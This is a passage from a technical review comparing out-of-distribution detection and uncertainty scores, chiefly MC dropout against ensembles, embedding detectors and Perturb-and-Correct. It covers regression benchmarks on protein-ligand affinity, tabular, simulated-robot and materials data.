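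They did not test disagreement among separately trained networks either, although they had already trained five GEMS networks and averaged their predictions. Calculating the variance of those five predictions would have required almost no extra computation and would have shown whether the problem lies with dropout or with prediction stability in general.

The table has no column for the likelihood alone. Graber and colleagues report that the likelihood's distributions for familiar and unfamiliar complexes overlap too much for reliable detection, but they give no AUROC. In their ranking of the 19 features, the log-likelihood separates ID from OOD complexes best, though several trajectory features come close. Without an AUROC for the likelihood alone, we can't tell how much the other 18 features improve detection.

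### Likelihood and prediction error

Graber and colleagues tested only the likelihood as a predictor of error. Across the validation set, CASF2016 and six of the seven families, the median log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.88 with GEMS's mean absolute error. On the same datasets, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.75 with $R^2$, the share of the variation in affinity that the predictions explain.

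With only eight datasets, a standard 95% interval for the correlation with the error is wide, from about −0.98 to −0.46. Leaving out the carbonic anhydrases is reasonable for testing whether the relation holds where the likelihood works, but a user would not know in advance that a new family is also an exception.

The evidence is weaker for individual complexes. Graber and colleagues fitted exponential curves relating likelihood to error, and 75.8% of the 6,223 complexes fell within the curves' bounds, while about 9% had errors above them. They fitted the curves to complexes from the same datasets, so the percentage does not show how well the curves would predict errors on a new protein family.

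This analysis divides absolute errors by the variance of the affinities in the dataset, so an error of 1 counts as 1 in a dataset with a variance of 1 but as 0.25 in one with a variance of 4. This adjusts for datasets in which affinities vary widely and are harder to predict. However, the scaled error is not in the affinity units a chemist would want, and computing it requires the measured affinities.

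Graber and colleagues add a theoretical argument. Let $L(x)$ be the negative log-likelihood of a complex, $L_{\text{typ}}$ its mean over ID complexes, $\sigma^2$ a bound on its variance, and $e(x)$ the error of GEMS. They assume that some function $\phi$, which never decreases, satisfies $e(x) \le \phi(L(x))$ for almost every complex. Then, for any margin $\alpha > 0$,

$$P_{\text{ID}}\big(e(x) > \phi(L_{\text{typ}}+\alpha)\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}.$$

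The error can exceed $\phi(L_{\text{typ}}+\alpha)$ only if $L(x)$ exceeds $L_{\text{typ}}+\alpha$, and Chebyshev's inequality limits how often that happens. With a margin of three standard deviations, for example, it happens for at most one ID complex in nine.

The result is correct but guarantees little. A constant $\phi$ equal to the largest possible error satisfies the assumption, so the inequality holds even if likelihood and error are unrelated. How informative the inequality is depends entirely on the shape of $\phi$, which has to come from measured errors. The probability also refers to ID complexes, so the result, like the bound that Mi and colleagues derived for dropout variance, gives no guarantee for the unfamiliar inputs that a detector is meant to catch.

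### Dropout and GEMS's errors

Graber and colleagues did not compare the Rate-In score with GEMS's errors, so the score could predict those errors even if its AUROC is low. GEMS predicts the CASF2016 benchmark well, for instance, so a score that detects errors should perhaps be low there.

Kopko, Graber and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment that allows a rough check. In *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks*, they trained GEMS without the same seven families and measured the correlation between its predictions and the true affinities within each family. The correlation averaged 0.470, compared with 0.815 on CASF2016 for a version trained on the filtered PDBbind data.

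| Family | GEMS's correlation with true affinity | Rate-In's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Urokinase-type plasminogen activators** | 0.717 | 0.664 |
| **Kinases** | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| **HSP82 chaperones** | 0.551 | 0.439 |
| **HIV-1 proteases** | 0.410 | 0.859 |
| **Transporter proteins** | 0.404 | 0.741 |
| **Oestrogen receptors** | 0.364 | 0.541 |
| **Carbonic anhydrases** | 0.236 | 0.337 |

The rank correlation between GEMS's accuracy on each family (the first column) and Rate-In's AUROC (the second) is about 0.36. It would be negative if Rate-In gave useful warnings, with higher scores for the families that GEMS handles badly. GEMS was worst at ranking ligands for the carbonic anhydrases, which also have the lowest Rate-In AUROC, meaning that Rate-In rated them as the most familiar family.

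The other scores do no better on this check, with rank correlations of about 0.43 for the embedding detectors and 0.00 for the diffusion-based score. With only seven families, none of these figures is reliable. A correlation within a family also measures how well GEMS orders the ligands, which a model can do well even if every prediction is two units too high. To settle the question, we would need the dropout variance and prediction error of each complex.

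## Results on other shifted regression data

Graber and colleagues tested one affinity model and one variant of the dropout score, Rate-In. Four other studies tested ordinary dropout on shifted regression data: two on small tabular datasets, one on simulated robots and one on crystalline materials. None compares dropout, embedding-based and likelihood-based scores on the same inputs, so they cannot confirm the full protein-ligand ranking. But each compares dropout with at least one other score, and dropout rarely performs best. Two more benchmarks focus on alternatives to dropout.

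### Unusual combinations of ordinary values

*Implicit Variational Inference* (Pequignot, Yeganehparast and colleagues, 2020) reports an early comparison on nine UCI datasets with between 308 and 45,730 examples each. They created artificial OOD inputs by drawing each feature's value at random between the lowest and highest in the data, independently of the other features. Each value is within range, but many of the combinations are unusual. For example, an artificial concrete mixture can have close to the highest cement and water contents in the data, even if no real recipe combines them.

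Their dropout networks had one hidden layer of 50 or 100 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.05. For each input, they drew 1,000 predictions and estimated the entropy of their distribution. If the predictions are roughly normal, entropy ranks inputs in the same order as variance does. They plotted the entropies of training, test and OOD inputs and found that dropout failed to distinguish the OOD inputs from the rest. Sampling error can't explain this failure, since it is only about 4% for a variance estimated from 1,000 predictions. An ensemble of five separately trained networks did distinguish the OOD inputs, as did Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But Pequignot and colleagues judged this from plots and gave no AUROC, so dropout may have had a weak signal that the plots don't show.

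Foong and colleagues' convexity result covers networks of this kind if dropout isn't applied to the inputs. It may explain part of the failure, but many of the artificial inputs probably lie outside the convex hull of the training data, where the result is less restrictive.

Pequignot and colleagues' own method gave the clearest separation. It trains a second network to generate weights for the regression network and rewards varied predictions on inputs from a chosen distribution. They chose the same uniform distribution that they used for the OOD test inputs, which gave their method an advantage over the others. The ensemble did not have this advantage, so its lead over dropout is more informative.

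Dropout did well on ordinary test data. On the concrete dataset, it had the best average log-likelihood of all the methods, −3.00, compared with −6.07 for the ensemble, but it failed to detect unfamiliar inputs from the same problem. Pequignot and colleagues trained the ensemble on squared error alone, which probably hurt its likelihood.

### Values far outside the training range

Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, used inputs much further from the training data. They added noise to every feature in ten UCI datasets, with a mean of four times the feature's standard deviation and a spread of half that standard deviation.

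This shift is very easy to detect. If a feature is roughly normal, its value alone separates shifted inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.996. Dropout may also detect this shift especially well, because larger inputs tend to produce larger activations and a larger variance. A good result on these data would therefore be only weak evidence for a score, though a bad one would be a serious failure.

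Franke and colleagues compared three scores on a small fully connected network with 128 units per hidden layer. For the dropout score, they inserted a dropout layer after each linear layer and took the standard deviation of the predictions from ten passes. They don't state the dropout rate. The second score was the standard deviation of the predictions from ten networks trained on resampled data.

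The third score, neural activation coverage, records which states each unit takes on ID data and flags inputs that put many units in rare states. The state of a unit with activation $z$ is

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(z\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right),$$

where $L$ measures how far the prediction is from the average ID prediction. A unit's coverage is 1 if its state was common on ID data and 0 if it never occurred. The score averages the coverage over each layer, adds up the layers and takes the inverse. If four units in a single layer have coverages of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.625 and the score is 1.6. If all four are in common states, the score is 1.

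Coverage is closely related to the dropout variance. For a unit directly before a single linear output, the product inside the sigmoid equals the unit's contribution to the prediction, $w_jh_j$, up to sign and a constant factor. The closed form for dropout sums the squares of these contributions, so it depends only on their magnitudes. Coverage measures whether each contribution has a familiar value, so it can also flag one that is unusually small.

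Franke and colleagues correlated each score with a label of 0 for ID inputs and 1 for OOD inputs. Coverage had the highest correlation on six of the ten datasets and was mostly comparable with the other two scores on the rest.

Some of this lead may come from the set-up. The coverage score was tuned for each dataset on synthetic OOD examples of the same kind as the test inputs. With only ten passes, the dropout standard deviation also has a sampling error of about 24%, which lowers its correlation with the OOD label. And correlation penalises a skewed score even if it ranks every input correctly. Suppose three ID inputs all score 1 and three OOD inputs score 2, 2 and 20. The AUROC is 1, but the Pearson correlation with the label is only about 0.50.

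The ranking changed when Franke and colleagues tested how well each score predicts error. On ID test data, coverage had the lowest correlation with squared error on seven of the ten datasets. They see this as a merit because it means coverage responds to shift and not to ordinary errors. Dropout or the ensemble would work better on most of these datasets for withholding bad predictions on familiar inputs.

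### Making perturbed models agree on familiar inputs

The case for dropout assumes that training makes the thinned networks agree on familiar inputs, but training enforces this only loosely. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, enforces it directly. The method builds an ensemble from one trained network and needs no further training of the network as a whole. To create one member, it does the following:

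1. Add random noise to the weights of a hidden layer, which changes its activations from $h(x)$ to $\tilde{h}(x)$.
2. Refit the weights $W$ and constants $b$ of the next layer so that, on a set $S$ of calibration examples, this layer again computes what it did in the original network.

If the original layer had weights $W_0$ and constants $b_0$, the refit minimises

$$\sum_{x\in S}\big\|W\tilde{h}(x)+b-\big(W_0h(x)+b_0\big)\big\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2+\lambda\|b-b_0\|^2.$$

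The $\lambda$ terms keep the new weights close to the old ones. The calibration examples come from the training data, but the refit does not use their targets.

Suppose a network receives two positive features, $a$ and $b$, that are always equal in the training data. Its only hidden unit computes $a$, and the output weight is 1, so the network predicts $a$. One member's noise makes the unit compute $a + 0.5b$. This equals $1.5a$ on the calibration data, so the refit changes the output weight to 2/3 to restore the prediction. Another member's unit computes $a - 0.5b$, which equals $0.5a$ on the calibration data, so its output weight becomes 2. The table leaves out the $\lambda$ terms and adds the variance from dropping the original hidden unit at a rate of 0.5.

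| Input $(a, b)$ | Original prediction | First member | Second member | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), familiar | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 0), unfamiliar | 2 | 1.33 | 4 | 4 |
| (20, 20), unfamiliar | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |

The corrected members agree on the familiar input and disagree on (2, 0), where the two features are no longer equal. Dropout can't separate these inputs because it gives both the same variance, and an embedding-based score can't because the hidden unit has an activation of 2 for both. The correction doesn't help detect the last input, whose features are far too large, because those features are still equal and the corrected members therefore agree.

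Quint proves a general version of this. Before the next layer's original weights act on it, the error that remains after the correction is

$$\Delta h(x)-\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\Delta h(x_i),$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in the activations caused by the noise and the $\alpha_i(x)$ are weights that follow from the least-squares fit. The members agree on an input if the changes on the calibration examples predict the change there. They can disagree if it follows a different pattern. An OOD input can therefore still produce little disagreement, as Quint acknowledges.

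### Simulated robots

Quint tested the method on 11 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each task, a network with four hidden layers of 200 ReLU units predicts the movement of a simulated body, such as a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. The ID data are movements recorded under an expert controller. In the strongest shift, the body receives random actions instead.

MC dropout was one of the baselines. Quint trained networks with dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.5 and chose the rate for each task by the likelihood on ID validation data. In eight of the 11 tasks, the chosen rate was the lowest, 0.05. This way of choosing is realistic because it needs no OOD examples, but it favours rates that do little harm to ID predictions, which may not be the best rates for detecting shift. Each dropout score used 100 forward passes, the ensemble had five networks, and Perturb-and-Correct had 50 members.

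The table gives the AUROC for detecting random actions, averaged over ten training runs. The last column gives the rank correlation between the dropout network's predicted variance and its squared error on the shifted data alone.

| Task | MC dropout | Ensemble | Perturb-and-Correct | Dropout variance and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ant** | 0.379 | 0.579 | 0.993 | 0.06 |
| **HalfCheetah** | 0.939 | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.08 |
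| **Hopper** | 0.624 | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.55 |
| **Walker2d** | 0.945 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.09 |
| **Swimmer** | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.26 |
| **Humanoid** | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.837 | 0.62 |
| **HumanoidStandup** | 0.726 | 0.543 | 0.977 | 0.67 |
| **Reacher** | 0.929 | 0.971 | 0.983 | 0.73 |
| **Pusher** | 0.972 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.45 |
| **InvertedPendulum** | 0.934 | 0.832 | 0.956 | 0.54 |
| **InvertedDoublePendulum** | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.44 |
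| **Mean** | **0.79** | **0.82** | **0.97** | **0.41** |

Dropout did far better here than Rate-In on proteins, where the mean AUROC was 0.58. By average rank, it came third of six, behind Perturb-and-Correct and the ensemble but ahead of three other approximate Bayesian methods. Its AUROC was above 0.9 on seven tasks, but on the ant and the humanoid it gave the shifted data lower out-of-distribution scores than the expert data. Hornauer and colleagues found a similar range for depth models, from 0.255 to 0.881.

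All five baselines scored below chance on the humanoid, with AUROCs between 0.173 and 0.288, so the reversal isn't specific to dropout. A humanoid that receives random actions falls over almost at once and never reaches the speed of an expert run, so its next movement may be easier to predict. Low variance would then match the small errors even though the inputs are OOD. Quint doesn't test this explanation. Perturb-and-Correct's good result on the humanoid is uncertain, because a separate study with 27 training runs and a different protocol gave an AUROC of only 0.343.

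Quint ranks inputs by total variance, which adds each network's estimate of the data noise to the spread of the dropout predictions, so these figures don't isolate the spread. If random actions raised the spread from 0.1 to 0.3 but lowered the estimated noise from 1.0 to 0.7, the total would fall from 1.1 to 1.0, and the shifted input would look more familiar even though the spread had tripled. The spread alone might therefore do better or worse than the figures in the table.

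The last column shows that a score can detect shift well but predict error poorly, or the reverse. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, dropout detected the shift with an AUROC of about 0.94, but within the shifted data its variance had almost no relation to the error. On the humanoid, dropout tended to give the shifted data lower variance than the unshifted data, yet its variance tracked the errors within the shifted data fairly well. The average correlation with the error was 0.41 for dropout, 0.56 for the ensemble and 0.71 for Perturb-and-Correct.

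Perturb-and-Correct added less than two seconds to the training time in the three tasks that Quint timed. Unlike a dropout score, it requires training inputs, and these experiments used 4,096. It needs one pass per member for each prediction, as dropout does.

The robot experiments don't test any score based on distance between embeddings, but Quint's tests on image classifiers include the Mahalanobis distance. Perturb-and-Correct had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance on the strongest shifts from CIFAR-10 (0.951 against 0.933), but a lower one on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs (0.879 against 0.926).

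### Embedding scores on materials

Embedding-based scores beat Rate-In on every protein test set, but they can fail almost completely. In the materials benchmark *MOOD*, Yu and colleagues applied 15 embedding detectors to graph neural networks that predict properties of crystals. They split each dataset by a rule about chemistry or crystal structure, such as whether a material is an oxide or is cubic, and used the larger group as ID data and the smaller as OOD data. They tested 264 combinations of five properties, four network designs and 15 rules, after removing those with too few OOD materials.

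The best detector, based on the cosine similarity between an input's embedding and the nearest training embedding, had a mean AUROC of 0.531. A normalising flow fitted to the embeddings had 0.520, and a one-class SVM had 0.496. Even the linear probe, which is trained on examples labelled ID and OOD, averaged only 0.543.

The choice of detector doesn't explain the low figures. Picking the best of six distance-based detectors for each setting after seeing the results raises the mean only to 0.553, whereas a similar selection on the protein data gave 0.78.

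Results differed widely between properties, which the averages don't show. For refractive index and shear modulus, the linear probe had a mean AUROC of about 0.60, and in some settings it separated the groups almost perfectly. For bulk modulus, formation energy and vibration frequency, it performed at chance. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a network can predict these properties without the details that distinguish the groups. This is plausible for bulk modulus, but formation energy depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so the chance-level result there is surprising and worth checking independently.

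In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's average error was no higher on the OOD group than on the ID group. In the other 153, detection was better where the error gap was larger. The fitted line for cosine similarity implies that the AUROC is about 0.18 higher when the OOD error is twice the ID error than when the two are equal. The error gap accounts for 45% of the variation in AUROC across these settings.

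The detectors were somewhat more useful for predicting errors. When Yu and colleagues discarded the inputs with the highest scores, the error on the remaining inputs fell more than when they discarded inputs at random. The detectors achieved between 14% and 37% of the improvement that discarding the worst predictions first would have achieved.

*MOOD* does not test dropout or ensembles, so it provides no evidence that dropout would do better. Dropout in earlier layers might still respond to a shift that does not show up in the embedding.

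### Dropout on materials

*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MatUQ, a benchmark that tests dropout on shifted materials data, but as a predictor of error rather than as an out-of-distribution score. MatUQ has 1,375 tasks from six datasets of 636 to 106,113 materials each. Most tasks hold out a cluster of similar materials or a region where examples are sparse, and networks trained on the rest are tested on it. For one family of splits, Tan and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made the prediction errors largest in five of the six datasets. These shifts are therefore more likely to harm predictions than those in *MOOD*.

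They trained 12 graph neural networks with a dropout rate of 0.1 just before the output layer. Each network has four outputs: a prediction $\gamma$ and three parameters, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe its uncertainty. A method called deep evidential regression turns these parameters into a score from a single pass,

$$\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}+\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}.$$

The first term is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty and the second data noise. With $\beta = 1$, $\nu = 4$ and $\alpha = 3$, the terms are 0.125 and 0.5, so the score is 0.625.

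Tan and colleagues compare this evidential score with the variance of $\gamma$ over 50 dropout passes and with D-EviU, which combines the two methods by averaging $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ over the 50 passes and putting the averages into the formula above. They report that D-EviU correlated most strongly with the prediction error in most tasks.

D-EviU uses dropout but ignores the spread of the predictions. If one pass predicts 4 and another predicts 8, with the same three uncertainty parameters, D-EviU has the same value as if both had predicted 6. Its success is therefore evidence for averaging the network's own uncertainty estimate over dropout passes, not for treating disagreement between the passes as a warning.

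The position of the dropout layer may limit the variance score. If $\gamma$ is a linear function of the units that dropout acts on, the closed form applies, and the variance can't depend on information that earlier layers have discarded.

### Overconfidence under shift

In 2023, Gustafsson and colleagues showed that good uncertainty estimates on ID data do not indicate good estimates under shift. They tested ten methods on eight image-regression datasets, including the cell-counting and household-wealth data. Most of the methods return an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals were well calibrated on data without a shift. On many of the shifted test sets, every method became highly overconfident, and its intervals contained far fewer than 90% of the true values.

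This happened even to conformal prediction, which has a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, the user finds a distance that is larger than 90% of the errors on held-out data, then extends an interval by that distance on either side of each new prediction. These intervals are guaranteed to contain the true value about 90% of the time if new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data. One of the datasets was designed to break this condition. The model learns to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle from images taken at the end of a contraction, when the ventricle is small, and is tested on images taken just before a contraction, when it is large. If 90% of the held-out errors were below 10 millilitres and the model underestimated the larger ventricles by 25, every interval would still be 20 millilitres wide and none would contain the true volume.

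Gustafsson and colleagues also let the model withhold predictions with high scores. They tested two scores computed from embeddings, one based on density under a mixture of normal distributions and the other on distance to the nearest neighbours. Methods using these scores did well compared with the others, but they too were overconfident in many cases. This partly agrees with the protein results, where embedding detectors were useful but far from perfect.

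The paper mentions dropout only as background, citing it as one way to approximate Bayesian inference. It uses ensembles to capture epistemic uncertainty, noting that they have been hard to beat in practice. Its results are therefore a warning about uncertainty estimates in general, not a measurement of the dropout score.

### Estimating accuracy on a whole test set

Dropout can also help estimate an object detector's accuracy on a whole unlabelled test set, without any decision about individual inputs. Object detectors are networks that draw boxes around the objects in an image. The box stability score, proposed in 2024, measures how much the predicted boxes change when dropout removes some of the network's features. The accuracy estimate is based on the average score over the test set.

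Estimating accuracy over a whole test set is easier than flagging single inputs, because differences between individual images largely cancel in the average. A stability score can rank ten test sets correctly by accuracy and still rank the images within each set hardly better than chance. The box stability results therefore don't show that a stability score can tell a detector whether to accept or reject a single protein or image.

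### Studies that tested dropout

The table lists the four studies with dropout results on shifted regression data. Only Quint reports AUROCs, so the others can't be compared directly with the protein figures.

| Study | Data and shift | Dropout settings | What it measures | Result for dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pequignot and colleagues | Nine tabular datasets, random combinations of ordinary values | Rate 0.05, 1,000 predictions | Shift detection, judged from plots | No visible separation, while ensembles showed some |
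| Franke and colleagues | Ten tabular datasets, every feature raised by about four standard deviations | Rate not stated, 10 passes | Shift detection, and error prediction on ID data | Behind activation coverage on at least six datasets for shift detection |
| Quint | 11 simulated bodies, random actions instead of expert ones | Rate chosen on ID data, usually 0.05, 100 passes | Shift detection and error prediction | AUROC from 0.288 to 0.997, mean 0.79; mean rank correlation with error 0.41 under shift |
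| Tan and colleagues | Six materials datasets, held-out clusters and sparse regions | Rate 0.1, 50 passes | Error prediction | Weaker correlation with error than D-EviU in most tasks |
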